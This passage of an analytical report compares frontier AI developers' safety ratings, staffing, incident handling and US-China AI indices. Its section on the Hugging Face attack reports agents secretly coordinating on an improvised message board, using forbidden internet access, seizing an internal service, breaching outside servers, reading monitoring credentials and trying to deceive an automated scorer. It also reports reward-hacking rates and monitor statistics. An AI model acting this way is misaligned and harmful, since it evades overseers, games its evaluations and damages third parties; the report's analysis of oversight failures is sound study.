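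The scores also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The average for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, was only 17 per cent. (The results section also gives 22.9 per cent, which is impossible because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7, so the average could not exceed 20.8.) Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security and sensibly keep quiet about it. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make such models. Even a deserved point does not show that the promise changed what the company did, since it might have done the same anyway.

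METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the safety policies of 12 companies for nine elements but does not grade the policies. All 12 policies describe safeguards for released models, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

The comparison, from December 2025, uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its account of the promise to pause was out of date within three months. Because it lists elements, it also counts a firm promise and a heavily qualified one as equal. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the eight companies with conditions for halting development (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun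 to erode before governments had set up a durable alternative.

The institute's index, published in July 2026, relies more on judgement. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores, using the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

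| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
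| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between editions but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. If five experts graded each domain, one of them could have kept OpenAI at C+ by raising its grade one step in two domains. The institute also added two indicators, so the editions did not measure quite the same thing. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is more reliable.

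A promise constrains a company only if breaking it has consequences, and Anthropic kept both its C+ and first place in the ranking after it dropped its promise to pause. The experts criticised the retreat, and one called it a "moving goalpost", but the promise was a small part of an index that also covers topics such as watermarks and whistleblowing.

The institute is not neutral either. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agree it is safe. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not do. These indicators partly measure whether a company agrees and cooperates with the institute.

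Its main weakness, like that of the other two studies, is that published documents are easier to score than practice. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek lost marks because they had no published safety framework, although the institute explained Chinese regulation to the experts to help them judge fairly. A company can also write a document to satisfy the assessor. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its RSP as the one it really used.

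Gray Swan's tests show how widely a company's documents and its models' behaviour can differ. Google DeepMind came third in the safety index, while xAI got an F. Yet DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 63 per cent of Gray Swan's reward-hacking tests, compared with 51 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. However, two of Google's larger models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. No single test of behaviour can replace the index, and none shows what a company does with its unreleased models.

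It may also become harder to score documents. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Some of the fall reflects new criteria and newly included companies. The safety index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the Hugging Face attack, any of the pauses that summer or the arrival of the evaluators.

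### When developers assess their rivals

Developers also assess one another, but their assessments deserve less weight because they stand to gain from the policies that follow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep the United States ahead during any slowdown by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, strengthening protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. Zvi lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that he backs. These policies might all make Americans safer, but they would also hold back companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which sell cheaper alternatives to Claude.

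An analyst who discounts a self-interested assessment should not assume the opposite is true. The Army's missile estimate of 1960 was self-interested, yet it was the closest to the truth. The analyst should check as much of a company's argument as possible against evidence the company does not control.

Amodei's case for chip controls holds up fairly well on that test. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But independent estimates of the American lead after Kimi K3 ranged from about one month to six. If American developers took an extra year and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would probably disappear. Anyone who wants both the extra time and a continued American lead therefore needs either an agreement with China or a way to slow it down, whether or not they have a financial stake in Anthropic.

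Amodei's claims about distillation are harder to check because Anthropic holds the records of who used Claude and chooses which to publish. It can count suspicious accounts, but it has a commercial reason to attribute a rival's progress to copying. Outsiders should give its counts more weight than its explanation of why Chinese models improved. They should give the most weight to statements that hurt the company. Amodei, for example, had little to gain from admitting that Anthropic's own models had attacked outside systems.

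## How strong OpenAI and DeepSeek are as organisations

OpenAI and DeepSeek have both built models near the frontier, but few measures of an organisation can be compared directly between them. OpenAI sells access to closed models, while DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, lets anyone download its main models.

### Staff, money and control

| Indicator | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Source of the figure |
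|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on a major release | 265 (o1, 2024) | 197 (V3, 2024) | The companies' own papers |
| Median citations per author, early 2025 | 338 (o1 authors) | 249 (authors of five papers) | Public research catalogue |
| AI chips, early 2025 | – | About 50,000 | Outside estimate |
| New versions of the main model, August 2025 to April 2026 | At least four | At least three | Public releases |

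No auditor has checked any of these figures. Author counts also understate the difference in size between American and Chinese developers. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and that Chinese developers paid roughly an eighth of American salaries. But total headcount exaggerates the difference in research strength, because a company with more customers needs more people to sell and support its products. Of V3's 197 authors, 148 worked only on research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles.

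If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, DeepSeek had about 330 for each of those 150 researchers and engineers. They could freely use far fewer, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer and needed some to serve its users. The final training of V3 used about 14 chips per person. Qian says shortages of compute leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas. A similar ratio for OpenAI would be misleading unless it excluded the chips used to serve customers.

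Revenue is a poor measure for comparing the strength of OpenAI and DeepSeek because other companies can host DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek. Press reports about private developers also often rely on unnamed sources and often give "annualised" revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year, its annualised revenue in the last month is $36 billion, but its actual revenue for the year is only about $24 billion.

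OpenAI's outside investors can withdraw their support, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security. DeepSeek's ties to High-Flyer gave it funding that didn't depend on sales, but made it dependent on how well one fund performed.

Governments can put pressure on both companies. American pressure is easier to see. In August 2026, for example, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Segal judges that the Communist Party is in command in China, which suggests that DeepSeek is less able than OpenAI to refuse an order, but a private instruction from an official would leave no public record. Huawei's engineers helped DeepSeek try to train a model on Chinese chips, which could reflect pressure from Beijing or a shortage of Nvidia chips.

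### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found past or present affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

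A Hoover Institution update from June 2026 covered seven papers and 356 authors. It had affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their entire careers in China. If all of the other 85 had done the same, the share would be 65 per cent, and if none had, it would be 41 per cent. In the first study, the ten authors without affiliations in OpenAlex had published very little and were probably young. If the same is true of the 85, the true share is likely to be closer to 65 per cent than to 41.

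Some of the career records look wrong. Everyone in the first study had worked on a DeepSeek paper, yet according to OpenAlex four of them had never studied or worked in China. It gave 15 authors a current American affiliation, and the American institutions on their records included Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when written in English, so OpenAlex may have merged the records of different people. Such errors would tend to add foreign jobs and citations, making DeepSeek's authors look more international and experienced than they were.

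Zegart and Johnston argued that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested. But the researchers' median of 249 citations was lower than the 338 for OpenAI's o1 authors. The median was higher for some smaller groups at DeepSeek, at 501 for the 31 "Key Team" members, who appeared on all five papers, and 565 for the 49 authors with American affiliations. However, it is unfair to compare part of DeepSeek's team with OpenAI's whole author list. By June 2026 the median for all of DeepSeek's authors had risen to 681. The Hoover Institution attributes this partly to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 papers received, so the rise is poor evidence of what the researchers had achieved before joining DeepSeek.

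### Whether Chinese researchers leave America

The Hoover studies cannot measure how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because they began with people who had worked for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America and 900 stay. A study of people who had worked for Chinese companies would find only some of the 100 who left, and might conclude that nearly everyone returns to China.

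Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, took a sample of 675 authors who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They tracked the 100 who had taken their undergraduate degrees in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

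This is much better evidence about retention. Thirteen of the 100 researchers sampled left in six years, or about 2.3 per cent a year. With a sample that small, the true share that stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent. The sample also leaves out researchers who arrived after 2019, and where someone did their undergraduate degree is only a rough guide to where they come from.

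Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3. Sheehan and Zhuang also found signs that America was attracting fewer new researchers. Chinese institutions' share of the sampled NeurIPS authors rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Some of that change may reflect who publishes. The Economist points out that many of America's best researchers work in secretive companies, while Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion.

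National retention doesn't show whether OpenAI keeps its staff, because a Chinese-born researcher who left OpenAI for Meta would still count among the 87. DeepSeek's author lists give a hint about its own retention. The Hoover Institution found 31 people on all of the first five papers and 31 on all seven. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so these should be the same people. But DeepSeek's V3 report credits some authors who had already left, so being named on a paper doesn't prove that someone still works there.

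Analysts could also follow careers through LinkedIn, though people may record a move late or not at all. LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, so it probably covers OpenAI's staff much better than DeepSeek's. Neither source shows who made the important decisions.

### AI as part of the workforce

Staff counts also leave out work that AI does. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent may spend only a few minutes on a small task, so these are not equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers. But AI is part of a developer's organisational strength, because a developer that uses agents well can do more than one would expect from its headcount.

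Anthropic tried to measure this contribution with a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

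Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its part in tasks. Records can also miss decisions that people made in conversation. The percentage can rise even if AI replaces no human work. Suppose Anthropic counted tasks equally and its staff led all 100 of them. If Claude then led 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share would rise from zero to 26 per cent, though staff would still lead 100 tasks.

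Other measures give quite different impressions. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code by May. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. These figures are compatible. If coding takes 40 per cent of researchers' time and Claude removes four-fifths of it, they can finish the same work in 68 per cent of the time:

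1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5

Research would then be about 1.5 times as fast. Speed is the most useful measure for comparing organisations, but it is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same company would have done without AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models. It said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

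Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar measures using a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Until they do, analysts can't use the 26 per cent to judge whether OpenAI or DeepSeek is ahead. It would also help if an outside group rated a sample of the same work records without seeing Claude's ratings.

An organisation that relies on agents also has to supervise them. Anthropic said that it screened every action on the platform before an agent carried it out. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. These figures measure how much Anthropic checks, but not how many harmful actions its monitors miss.

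### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The next table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
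| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, rebuilt the service and allowed cyber tests to resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
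| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to realise that its agents might be responsible. But the first alert came two weeks before the attack, so the main failure was in how the company handled its warnings. One team knew about the message board in May, and responders saw it in June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. A company can employ excellent researchers and still lack a reliable way to pass what they notice to someone with the authority to stop a test.

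Containment was also slow. On 19 July agents gained access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence of harm to customer data or its products. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running.

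OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company built this monitoring knowing what had gone wrong, and it might miss a less familiar attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a test, which address the failure in June more directly than monitoring does.

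Hugging Face had its own weaknesses. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Hugging Face still discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two METR employees and one Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

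OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This matters for control because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer. The disagreement also shows why a company's own investigation is not enough, even when the company is frank about its failures.

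The outside review focused on 7 to 13 July and on what the agents did, so it gives little independent evidence about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue or how well they responded afterwards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts, rerun the models and search their training data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

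OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing its role in the intrusion the day after it found the evidence, but it would have struggled to keep that role secret. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police, and its investigation had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of openness than it would have been if nobody else could have traced the intrusion to OpenAI.

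### How secure a developer's models are

A developer also needs to stop outsiders from stealing its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders |
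| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. A company can publish its security policies, but fully describing its defences would help attackers. Outsiders can see some failures, which may show that a company has not reached the level it claims. But a lack of reported thefts doesn't show that its security is strong, because the company may have hidden a theft or failed to notice it. OpenAI did not notice for more than a week that its own agents were attacking another company.

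The July incident doesn't establish OpenAI's level either. The agents started inside its research systems, as a malicious insider might, and the access they gained suggests those systems were poorly protected against insiders at the time. But OpenAI did not report that the agents took any model weights, and it has since rebuilt many of its defences.

Security levels are less informative about DeepSeek than about OpenAI because anyone can already download DeepSeek's released models. A thief would only need to steal its unreleased models or training methods. DeepSeek might therefore need less security than OpenAI, but that would not mean it was better at security.

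### Comparing an open company with a silent one

An analyst who counted only reported incidents would favour the company that reported fewer. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. The first appears eight times as dangerous, although they are equally bad at controlling their systems. To correct the count, the analyst would need to know what share of its incidents each company discloses, which outsiders don't know.

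OpenAI may look even worse in future, because in September it promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models and released the first six. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. DeepSeek may have fewer such incidents because it has fewer agents or weaker models, but its silence is not evidence that it controls its models better.

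Incidents that victims or independent researchers discover allow a fairer comparison, because a developer is less able to hide them. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and outsiders found traces of restricted chips in DeepSeek's models after the company had denied using them. These two cases are far too few to rank the companies.

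## How national rankings compare the United States and China

Countries publish far more data about themselves than AI developers do. Several organisations combine such data into composite indices, which rank countries by a weighted sum of many indicators. The United States ranks first in three widely used AI indices, while China ranks second in two and eighth in the third.

### How an index is built

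The makers of an index first choose their indicators, such as research papers, data centres and laws. These have different units, so the next step is to normalise them, which means putting them on a common scale. A usual formula gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (country − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Index makers can defensibly rescale either raw figures or their logarithms, but the choice can change a country's score considerably. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the lowest country had 1,000, rescaling the raw figures from 0 to 100 would give China 100 and the United States 19. Taking logarithms first, as index makers often do when a few countries are much larger than the rest, would raise the American score to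 78.

The makers then give each indicator a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose State A scores 90 for its models and 50 for adoption, while State B scores 60 and 85.

| Weight on models | Weight on adoption | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 74 | 70 |
| 40% | 60% | 66 | 75 |

State A leads whenever models count for more than about 54 per cent of the total. Better data cannot settle whether models should count for that much. An analyst who wants to know which state will build the strongest model next year would favour the first row, and one who wants to know whose economy will gain more from AI would favour the second.

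Correlated indicators can change the weights without anyone intending it. If a ranking uses three indicators for models that always give the same score and one for adoption, and weights all four equally, models count for 75 per cent of the total. State A then leads by 80 to 66.

Adding scores also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. A country that scores 100 for electricity and 20 for chips averages 60, the same as a country that scores 60 for both, although extra power can't replace missing chips. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root gives the unbalanced country about 45 and leaves the other at 60. The United Nations has combined the parts of its Human Development Index in a similar way since 2010.

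### Where the two countries rank

| Index | What it covers | Weights | US | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2025 | AI activity in 36 countries | Stanford's default, which users can change | 1st | 2nd | India 3rd |
| Global AI Index, 2024 | Investment, innovation and implementation in 83 countries | Fixed by the publisher | 1st | 2nd | Singapore 3rd, UK 4th |
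| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit in 195 countries | 10 to 25% for each of six pillars | 1st | 8th | France 2nd, UK 3rd, Singapore 7th, India 27th |

Stanford's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) combines 42 indicators in eight groups: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy, public opinion and infrastructure. Some of the measures are loose. For example, the tool measures responsible AI by the number of conference papers on the subject, which reflects how much a country's researchers write about it but not whether its companies practise it.

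The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59 in the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, according to AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. Stanford HAI describes the default weights as its team's own assessment of what matters and invites users to change them. China led in patents and academic publications, so a user who counted only those could put China first.

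Counts of papers, patents and laws favor large countries. When Stanford's researchers divided by population, Singapore rose to near the top. Totals better show which countries can carry out a frontier training run, since a run needs a huge amount of compute regardless of the country's population. Figures per person better show how widely AI is used in ordinary work.

Tortoise Media, a British news company, first published the Global AI Index. Fattorini and colleagues, who were promoting a competing tool, list the index's fixed weights and its larger number of indicators that aren't specific to AI as limitations. The second limitation still matters, because a country can gain on a general measure of research spending without doing any more in AI.

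### Why China came eighth

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced the Government AI Readiness Index for Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. They ask a different question, how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and answer it with 69 indicators in six pillars. The published totals fit weights of 25 per cent each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15 per cent each for governance and public-sector adoption, and 10 per cent each for policy capacity and resilience. In that order, China's score is:

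0.25 × 78.4 + 0.25 × 74.7 + 0.15 × 91.1 + 0.15 × 49.0 + 0.10 × 92.5 + 0.10 × 77.3 ≈ 76.3

The United States scored 88.4. Only 1.5 points separated China from Britain in third place, so China's rank is much less certain than it looks.

China's score of 49 for public-sector adoption lowered its rank the most. The United States scored 93 on that pillar and Uganda 71. Uganda's government seems unlikely to use AI so much more than China's, and Iida and colleagues say that China's rank probably understates its capabilities. Outsiders have little access to data on what the Chinese government has deployed, so secrecy may partly explain the low score.

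China would have come second overall if it had scored 80 for public-sector adoption, about the same as South Korea, or if the index had left that pillar out. With equal weights for all six pillars, it would have come twelfth. Different weightings of the same data can therefore put China almost anywhere from second to twelfth.

Index makers have no good way to handle missing data of this kind. They can enter a zero, which lowers a secretive country's score, or leave the indicator out, which may raise it. They can also fill the gap with the average for similar countries, but it is hard to say which countries are similar to China.

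Changes between editions can mislead readers too. China rose from 23rd in the 2024 index to 8th in 2025, but Oxford Insights had changed both its question and its indicators, so the rise doesn't measure a year of Chinese progress. The first version of the 2025 index, published in December, also contained errors. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that it put China sixth, with a score of 75.55. The January correction raised China's score but lowered its rank.

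### How far the indices agree

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared countries' scores in different indices. The average correlation among five indices was 0.47, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. It fell to 0.33 when he added two more that focus on governance and responsible AI. Scores from Stanford's tool and the Global AI Index were closely correlated, at 0.88.

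He also measured the difference between each country's best and worst rank across the seven indices, which was 4 places for the United States, 31 for China and 61 for India. These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the lists have different lengths. Stanford's ranking stops at 36th place, while a country can come 100th in one that covers most of the world.

Levy Yeyati was proposing his own index, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of the others. His comparison still supports the conclusion that the United States' position hardly changes from one index to another, while China's depends heavily on whether the makers count research and industry or try to judge its government from outside.

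### Profiles without a total

Some analysts describe each country's strengths separately, without combining them into an overall score. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which the American bank's geopolitics unit wrote for clients, compares the two countries on policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security. Its scorecard shows which country has the advantage on each dimension and which way it is moving.

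A profile can show how a weakness in one area limits a strength in another. JPMorganChase reports that the United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China has 31.9, but that as many as 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle, partly because China can't fill them with advanced chips. The idle estimate relies on a press report from March 2025, but if it is even roughly right, an index that counted data centres would overstate China's usable capacity.

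The bank's scorecard does include an overall verdict, which is that the United States has a "meaningful" lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than many people think. The authors based this verdict on their judgement, so readers can't recalculate it with different weights as they can with Stanford's tool. They also presented CAISI's results under the heading "Chinese Models Closing the Performance Gap", although CAISI's trend lines showed the gap growing. The bank advises companies on geopolitical risk, so it may find a close contest more useful to write about than a settled one.

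CSIS gives no score and focuses more on how the two countries depend on each other. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and 286 Chinese companies have listed shares on American exchanges. An index would count Airbnb's chatbot as American adoption and Qwen as a Chinese model, without recording the connection between them. CSIS comes closer to a net assessment here because it considers what each country would lose if the other withdrew. Its analysis doesn't show which country is ahead, but it may help a minister decide whether to restrict Chinese models.

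### Horowitz on armed forces

None of these measures shows whether a state can make good use of what it has. That depends on its absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, adopt and use technology developed elsewhere. Two American political scientists have tried to explain why some states are better at this than others, Michael Horowitz by studying armed forces and Jeffrey Ding by studying whole economies.

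In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that adopting a military innovation requires both money and organisational change, since a new way of fighting may require different training, different promotions and a different branch in charge. He called this adoption-capacity theory. When an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states adopt it. When it requires a lot of reorganisation, flexible armed forces have the advantage and some rich ones fail to adopt it.

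Horowitz looked for signs of a military's flexibility that an observer could see in advance, to avoid calling it flexible only after it had succeeded. The signs were how much it spent on experimentation, how broadly it defined its main task, and how old it was, since older organisations have had more time to build up groups that can block change.

Aircraft carriers are his best-known case. Britain pioneered them during the First World War and had the money and experience to stay ahead. But the Royal Navy kept treating carriers mainly as support for battleships, and the Royal Air Force controlled its aircraft for most of the interwar period. The United States and Japan overtook Britain. Suicide bombing also fits the theory, because it costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Younger groups adopted it more readily than older ones with established methods, such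 as the Provisional IRA.

Critics can point out that states also change when they are frightened, and that Japan and the United States had a particular reason to build carriers because they expected to fight each other across the Pacific. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli raised a different objection in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argued that modern weapons have become so complex that a state with the money and will to copy one may still lack the engineering knowledge to do it.

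Open-weight models weaken that last objection for AI software, because an army can download a capable model without knowing how to build one. They also reduce the cost. If Horowitz is right, organisation should therefore explain more of the differences in armed forces' use of AI than it did for aircraft carriers.

### Ding on whole economies

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that countries gain more when general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, spread through the rest of the economy. Electricity and computing are examples, and the spread usually takes decades. A common view holds instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking most of its profits. On Ding's account, the country that benefits most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and connects them with researchers, even if another country makes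 the discoveries.

Ding tested this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and adapt machinery. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, while the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries and became the most productive large economy. In the third, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to computing spreading more widely through the American economy.

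Three cases can't rule out other causes, such as the United States' huge domestic market and abundant raw materials, or Japan's financial crash. AI could also break the pattern if it speeds up research on its own successors, because the leading developer might then gain a large advantage before other industries have time to adopt AI. Ding's theory is about productivity over decades, so it offers little guidance on a cyber weapon that matters within months.

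JPMorganChase cites Ding for the claim that adoption can matter more than discovery, and it presents adoption as China's strength. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that observers who count papers and patents therefore overestimate its long-term prospects.

### Which economy uses AI more

CSIS compared three surveys and found that they contradict one another.

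| Survey | What it measured | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI at work | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. The surveys also count different things. A company may say it uses AI when only one department is trying out a chatbot. In the first survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. Microsoft counts people, including those who don't work for a company, and may have less data on activity in Chinese apps.

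CSIS also cites a McKinsey finding that 25 per cent of Chinese respondents regularly used AI for work, compared with 15 per cent in North America. Another 31 per cent in China and 42 per cent in North America used it for both work and private purposes. The 25 and 15 per cent are probably people who used AI only for work. If so, total work use was almost level, at 56 per cent in China and 57 per cent in North America.

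Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. China's larger total could help its developers, who learn from how people use their products. The percentage is more relevant to Ding's theory, because productivity depends on how much of the economy has changed.

Many industrial robots repeat a fixed set of movements and use no AI, so China's five-to-one lead over the United States in factory robots is weaker evidence of AI adoption than is often assumed. China also has far more factory workers, so its lead per worker is smaller. The United States leads in cloud computing, through which most companies reach AI models, and CSIS thinks China's low cloud adoption makes it harder for the country to spread AI quickly. The two indicators favour different countries because one measures adoption through machines and the other through office software.

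The United States ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, behind Singapore at 61 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 54, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Overall, the evidence does not support the common claim that China is clearly ahead in using AI. It is also too limited to show that the United States is ahead, because none of the surveys measures what people produce with the technology.

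### Which military can use AI

A lead of a few months in developing models may matter little if armed forces take years to adopt them. Suppose American developers finish a model six months before Chinese developers finish a comparable one, but the American military takes four years to put its model into service and the Chinese military takes three. The Chinese military would then have its model in service six months before the American military.

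Those adoption times are invented, and there is little good evidence on the real ones. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". A system needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to older equipment. Many military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to build AI that works without reliable communications, but it is at an early stage.

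AI is further along in intelligence and planning, where staff already use software from companies such as Palantir. This fits Horowitz's theory, because an analyst can use a program that sorts reports without changing how a battalion fights, whereas a commander who relies on autonomous drones has to change training, tactics and the chain of command.

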